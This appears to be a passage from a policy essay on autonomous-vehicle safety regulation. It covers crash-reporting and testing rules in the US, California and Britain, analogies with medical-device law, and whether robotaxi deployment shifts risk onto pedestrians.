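None of the main rules for driverless cars sets both a maximum crash rate and the confidence with which a company must show that its cars stay within that limit.

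American federal law doesn't require companies to prove a car's crash rate before releasing it. They must report crashes afterwards, but Teoh and colleagues confirm that in July 2026 there was still no national requirement to report mileage, and nobody can apply the stopping rule without mileage figures. In June 2025, the regulator also stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts. That makes the reports more like police data, but a fall in reported crashes after that date may not be an improvement. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand, as they did, will become impractical as fleets grow.

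This may change, because NHTSA plans to consider mandatory reporting of fleet sizes and miles, as quoted in Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. The government is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its latest strategy includes federal safety standards (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). Behaviour tests could check whether a car stops for a school bus, but they could not measure its death rate.

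California has the clearest stages. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to deploy. In 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The 50,000 miles for cars ensure some experience but are far too few to measure safety. At the national rate for human drivers, a car would average about 0.17 police-reported crashes over that distance. Even a system that crashed five times as often would have a 44% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash.

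Besides its "careful and competent" standard, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires safety principles that aim for safer roads overall. It also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish its findings, but it sets no crash rate or level of evidence.

Medical-device law comes closer to a statistical threshold. European manufacturers must report serious incidents individually. For less serious incidents and expected side effects, they must report any statistically significant increase that could affect whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks. They must specify the method and observation period beforehand in their monitoring plan, but they choose both themselves, so a manufacturer could pick a method that rarely detects anything. The rule also applies only to increases over what the manufacturer expected, so it would not reveal that a device had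 always missed more cancers than doctors do.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI devices get planned software changes approved in advance. The manufacturer must describe each change, how it will test the change and what result the change must achieve. Driverless cars have no preset rule of this kind. However, the device tests usually measure accuracy, and a device can become more accurate while making more dangerous errors.

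### Who should bear the risk

Supporters of faster deployment argue that the evidence is already good enough. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's record to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument, makes a similar case. The researcher Henry Liu had said that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that the raw data were missing. The article replies that anyone can download the records of serious crashes.

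They are right about injuries, where even a strict sequential test would favour Waymo. But the comparison with medicine also supports caution. Well-run trials stop early only if the results cross a threshold set in advance, and Waymo's results for deaths have not crossed even the ordinary significance threshold. Patients also agree to take part in a trial, and robotaxi passengers make a similar choice, but pedestrians who cross in front of the cars do not.

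Koopman and Widen therefore argue that reducing total deaths is not enough. Among other conditions, they want companies to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and to prevent their cars from driving negligently. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a hypothetical example of robotaxis that save 30,000 lives overall but kill 10,000 schoolchildren by breaking traffic laws, and predicts that the public would not accept them.

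That example is extreme, but total deaths can hide smaller transfers of risk. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance, 80 of them among people in vehicles and 20 among pedestrians. A fleet that cut deaths in vehicles to 16 but doubled pedestrian deaths to 40 would reduce total deaths by 44%. Someone who counts every life equally could still favour deploying it while engineers worked on the danger to pedestrians, but someone who thinks it is wrong to put pedestrians at greater risk to make other people safer would not.

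Waymo's injury record shows no sign of such a transfer, but there have been too few deaths to test for one in fatalities. A regulator who wanted to protect pedestrians could set a separate stopping rule for pedestrian deaths. Because pedestrians account for nearly a fifth of American road deaths, it would take more than five times as much driving to trigger that rule as to trigger one that counted all deaths.
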